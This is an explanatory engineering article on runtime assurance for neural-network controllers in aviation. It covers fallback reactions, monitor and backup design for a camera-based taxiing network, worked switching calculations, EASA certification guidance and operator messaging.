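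| Reaction | What must be true for it to be safe | Aviation case |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last good value | The true value changes little during the hold, and the system checks the next value before using it | Qantas 72: the PRIMs held the angle for 1.2 seconds, then accepted an unchecked sample that started the dive |
| Use another source | The fault has not spread to the second source, whose error is small compared with the safety margin | Airbus's backup speed, accurate to 15 knots; on Air France 447 a pilot switched to a probe that was also iced |
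| Limit the component's authority | The system can survive the worst output within the limit, even if it repeats | 737 MAX: Boeing first limited each MCAS activation, and limited the total only after two crashes |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The simpler controller can cope with the current situation without the lost data, and its users know how it behaves | Air France 447: alternate law worked, but the pilot had no training in its roll control at high altitude |
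| Stop the function and tell the operator | The system stays safe without the function until someone repairs it | Redesigned MCAS: it shuts down when the vanes disagree, and the aircraft can still land safely |
| Hand over control | A trained person is available, understands the problem and has enough time | Air France 447; thirteen earlier crews kept control, though none followed the procedure |

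An engineer can estimate how long a held value stays usable by dividing the error the system can tolerate by the fastest rate at which the true value can change. An aircraft taxiing at 25 knots with its nose 5 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at 1.1 metres per second. If its steering can tolerate an error of half a metre, a held position stays usable for about 0.45 seconds. That is 13 frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second, so holding can cover a few bad frames but not a loss of visibility in fog that lasts longer.

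A false alarm does almost no harm if the system only holds a value for a moment, but it can do a lot if the system hands control to a startled person. That is a reason to start with the mildest reactions and move to more disruptive ones only if the flag persists. Unlike these reactions, a limit on the network's authority can apply all the time, so it also works when the detector misses an error. However, a tight limit prevents the network from making a large correction when one is needed.

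### Runtime assurance

Engineers have combined several of these reactions in an architecture called runtime assurance. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, describes its parts. The steps below apply them to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

1. The network, which nobody has been able to verify fully, works out a steering command from a camera image.
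2. A separate function checks the sensor data that the monitor and the backup will use.
3. The monitor uses those data to predict whether the aircraft will stay within its safe limits.
4. If it will, a switch passes the network's command to the steering. If not, the switch disconnects the network and connects the backup.
5. The backup, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, brings the aircraft to a safe state. It might only be able to brake.

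The safety argument works by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the aircraft safe from there. The aircraft starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor lets the network keep control only if the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over while the aircraft is still recoverable, so it can keep the aircraft safe. The argument holds even if the network produces the worst possible command, because it makes no assumptions about how the network works. It requires a correct calculation of which states are recoverable and an accurate measurement of the current state.

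Brat and Pai recommend that engineers verify the backup from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. Air France 447 did not meet this standard. The aircraft was easily recoverable when its autopilot disconnected, but nobody had shown that the backup, alternate law and two pilots, would keep it flying.

Brat and Pai also recommend that the conditions that disable the network should not disable the monitor, and that the monitor and backup be simpler than what they guard. Keeping them simpler can be hard. Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace raised this as a potential problem in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), because if a simple program could check the network's outputs and replace them, there would be less need for the network.

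During taxiing, a position too imprecise for steering an aircraft can still be used to guard it. A position accurate to a metre, for example, is too coarse for following a centreline closely but good enough to keep the wheels on the pavement.

Runtime assurance was in use before it was applied to neural networks. Some military aircraft carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which contains no machine learning. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, warns the pilot, and flies a recovery if the pilot doesn't respond. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the human pilot is the complex, unverifiable controller in this case. The paper also describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify a neural network that controls an aircraft.

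### How late can the switch come?

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a suitable case for a worked example, an aircraft that taxis by camera at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. Suppose it must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and that the backup can only brake. The network develops a fault and steers the aircraft off at an angle θ. If the brakes take effect t seconds after the monitor detects the problem and then slow the aircraft at a rate a, it moves sideways before stopping by

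(v t + v² / 2a) × sin θ

where v is its speed. The table assumes a delay of one second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, and a constant heading until the aircraft stops.

| Speed | Angle to centreline | Sideways movement before stopping | Latest safe offset for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 knots | 5° | 4.7 m | 3.3 m |
| 25 knots | 10° | 9.4 m | None |
| 10 knots | 5° | 1.0 m | 7.0 m |
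| 10 knots | 10° | 2.0 m | 6.0 m |

In every row, a monitor that waited until the aircraft was 8 metres from the centreline would switch too late. In the second row, even switching exactly on the centreline is too late, so the monitor has to act on the angle before it reaches 10 degrees, or keep the speed down.

Confirmation time and measurement error both reduce the largest offset at which the monitor can still switch safely. In the first row, one more second of confirmation reduces it by 1.1 metres and a possible one-metre error in the monitor's position estimate reduces it by another metre, which takes it from 3.3 metres to 1.2. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing wanted its own taxiing network to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, so a monitor set at 1.2 metres could stop an aircraft that the network was steering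 well enough. Slowing down is a better solution, because braking distance falls with the square of the speed.

### Taxi and flight tests

That Boeing network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. Researchers have tested several kinds of monitoring on it, mostly before 2025.

In 2020 Cofer described a demonstration of runtime assurance for this task. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without a neural network:

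- The preferred monitor added up velocity measurements from GPS.
- The next looked for the painted centreline with conventional image processing, and could also correct the GPS estimate.
- The last added up accelerations from the inertial sensors, and served only when the other two were unavailable.

The order makes sense. Obscured markings would disturb both the network and the image-processing monitor, but not GPS. This is the common-cause failure that Brat and Pai warn about. The inertial estimate is independent of both the camera and GPS, but it soon drifts. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30.

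The system predicted where the aircraft would stop and could command NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. SLOW shortened the stopping distance, which gave the network time to improve its estimate and avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

To provoke failures, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how often they intervened or how many interventions were unnecessary, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

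In this design, the monitors that could stop the aircraft measured its position. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, to help the system recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. This arrangement seems right, because a wrong position endangers the aircraft even when the image looks ordinary.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues put the check inside the network instead. They extracted rules from TaxiNet that tend to hold when its answers are right. If an image failed the check, the system took another, and it aborted after a set number of failures in a row. On 11,108 representative images, the network chose the correct one of three classes for the aircraft's heading 70% of the time, and 82.1% of the images passed the check.

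Those figures imply frequent aborts. If failures were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.179³, or 0.6%, so a system that made one steering decision per second would abort about every three minutes. Requiring five consecutive failures would extend this to an hour and a half. That estimate is unrealistic, however, because each image is usually almost identical to the last, so failures tend to occur together.

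Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mix of images stays the same over time, so their analysis can estimate the risk from TaxiNet's ordinary mistakes but not from unfamiliar conditions. They leave relaxing this assumption to future work. *SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet under one such condition, using images corrupted by noise. In the simulation, TaxiNet steered a Cessna that started 5 metres off the centreline and taxied 100 metres. The aircraft was required to have a 90% chance of getting within 1 metre of the centreline, and it did not meet that requirement.

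Collins later moved from taxiing to collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup each planned a way for a test aircraft to avoid an intruder. The monitor predicted both aircraft's paths under each plan, checked the separation, and chose a plan. The tests included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network, but Cofer again reports no success rates.

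This monitor always has the backup's plan ready to compare, so it can check that the backup still works before the backup is needed. Mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network also showed why a backup is worth having. The network always turned away when the two aircraft were dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but it did not always turn away when an oncoming intruder was already at the minimum distance.

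More recent work has turned to landing. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues applied a geometric check from satellite navigation to a runway-finding network. Brat and Pai count the original satellite-navigation method as a form of runtime assurance. The check provides only the monitor, however, and the system still needs a response when the check fails. On an approach, this usually means breaking off the landing and climbing away, which is safe as long as the monitor gives its warning before the aircraft is too low or too short of fuel.

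### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA builds its guidance around the operational design domain, the range of conditions that engineers designed a learned component to handle. For a camera-based system, this might include weather, brightness, contrast and blur. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA tells applicants to write requirements for monitoring both that domain and the component's performance, detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and recording data.

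An input can be outside the system's design domain, unlike its training data, or both. Thick fog may be outside the design domain, and a visibility sensor could detect it. The same sensor could not detect an odd pattern of tar on a sunny runway, which is inside the design domain but may look like nothing in the training data.

EASA also wants proof that the training and test data leave no critical gaps within the domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) of the German Aerospace Center address this requirement in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*. Such proof is feasible when a system has only a few numerical inputs but very hard when the inputs are images, so a runtime detector will remain important for cameras.

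None of this is binding yet, and the main documents were still in progress in late 2026.

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for AI that assists people or works with them | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
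| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Published on 10 November 2025; EASA had not answered the comments by September 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard for developing and certifying equipment that uses machine learning | Draft; publication due on 31 December 2026 |

The dates for the first three come from EASA (2026), its consultation announcement and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. AVweb also reports that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The standard is a joint project of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In August 2025 they were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

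For now, regulators mostly limit the damage a learned component can do. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first exclude learned components from the two most demanding assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The FAA works from individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore bad advice.

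Experts disagree on how far a monitor should reduce the assurance required of the component it checks. According to Cofer's 2020 presentation, the committee behind ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, hoped that a good enough monitor would let manufacturers change the complex component without recertifying the aircraft. Brat and Pai argue that adding runtime assurance does not remove the obligation to assure the component itself. The induction argument supports the committee's position because it holds for any network, but it assumes a perfect monitor and backup. The history of airliner monitors gives good reason to want a decent network as well.

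### When to give control back

A system that returns control as soon as the alarm stops can switch back and forth. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's backup can steer, and takes over when the aircraft is 3.3 metres from the centreline. If the network is still misreading the image and gets control back at 3.2 metres, it will steer the aircraft straight back out. The usual solution is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away, such as being less than 1.5 metres from the centreline for at least five seconds.

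A good position alone is not enough to show that the network has recovered, because the backup may be steering well. The network can keep computing commands while it is disconnected, and the monitor can compare the network's estimates with GPS. A period of close agreement is direct evidence of recovery.

A component that resumes operation also needs a sensible target, which the flight director bars on Air France 447 lacked when they reappeared. A network with memory of earlier frames could similarly resume with an outdated estimate of its surroundings, so it should restart from the current position and the operator's last deliberate instruction.

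Whether to latch depends on what the fallback lacks and what caused the flag. A broken vane stays broken until someone repairs it, but low sun stops affecting a camera once the aircraft turns, so automatic return is more attractive for many learned components than for failed sensors. Latching is better if the fallback is nearly as good as the normal mode, if each switch disturbs a person who is steering, or if the flags keep coming back. A simple compromise is to allow two automatic returns and latch on the third flag within ten minutes.

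The system should also log each intervention and report it to its engineers, even when the operator noticed nothing, because automatic recovery can hide a growing problem. Malaysia 124's ADIRU, for example, worked for four years with a failed accelerometer. If a network drops out for a few seconds every sunny afternoon, its engineers should find out so they can retrain it.

### Telling the operator what has gone

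A useful message gives the cause, the lost function, what is steering now and any new limit. For the taxiing aircraft it might read "Camera steering off, low sun. Steering by GPS. Maximum 10 knots." The A330's message "PROT LOST" gave only the lost function, and imprecisely. The cause is harder to give for a learned component, because a detector that measures distance from the training data produces only a score. Checks on brightness or blur are weaker detectors, but they can identify the cause.

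The display also has to distinguish "no problem" from "no data", which the stall warning on Air France 447 failed to do. If a camera fails and the anomaly detector has nothing to score, the operator should see that the detector has stopped.

### Where the comparison with airliners breaks down

An airliner has to keep flying, so every fallback on it must work for hours. Many robots can brake to a halt in seconds, which makes their backups much easier to build and verify. But stopping is safe only in some places. Cofer's taxi system had to minimise unnecessary stops because another aircraft might need the runway. A car stopped in a motorway lane or a robot stopped on a level crossing is also unsafe. In these cases the monitor has to switch to the backup while the machine can still reach a safe place, so the stopping distance in the calculation has to include the journey there and may be a kilometre.

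Airliners also have two trained people in the cockpit. Experiments with learned controllers can do something similar. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a test aircraft on which a safety pilot watches throughout and can take over from both the network and its runtime assurance. Few products can offer that. The person responsible may be a car owner looking at a phone or a supervisor watching twenty robots. EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Its newest category, advanced automation, allows for operations with nobody present, in which case the reaction in the last row of the table is unavailable.

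The most serious difference is that a car's monitor may have no independent way to locate a hazard. An aircraft's monitor can use GPS and a chart to calculate how close the aircraft is to the runway edge, but no chart shows where pedestrians are. If only the suspect network can detect them, the monitor cannot calculate when the car has to brake, so it never triggers the verified backup. Engineers can add a different sensor, though lidar and cameras often miss the same objects. They can also make the car drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects people, which limits the damage from a miss but makes the car slower all the time.
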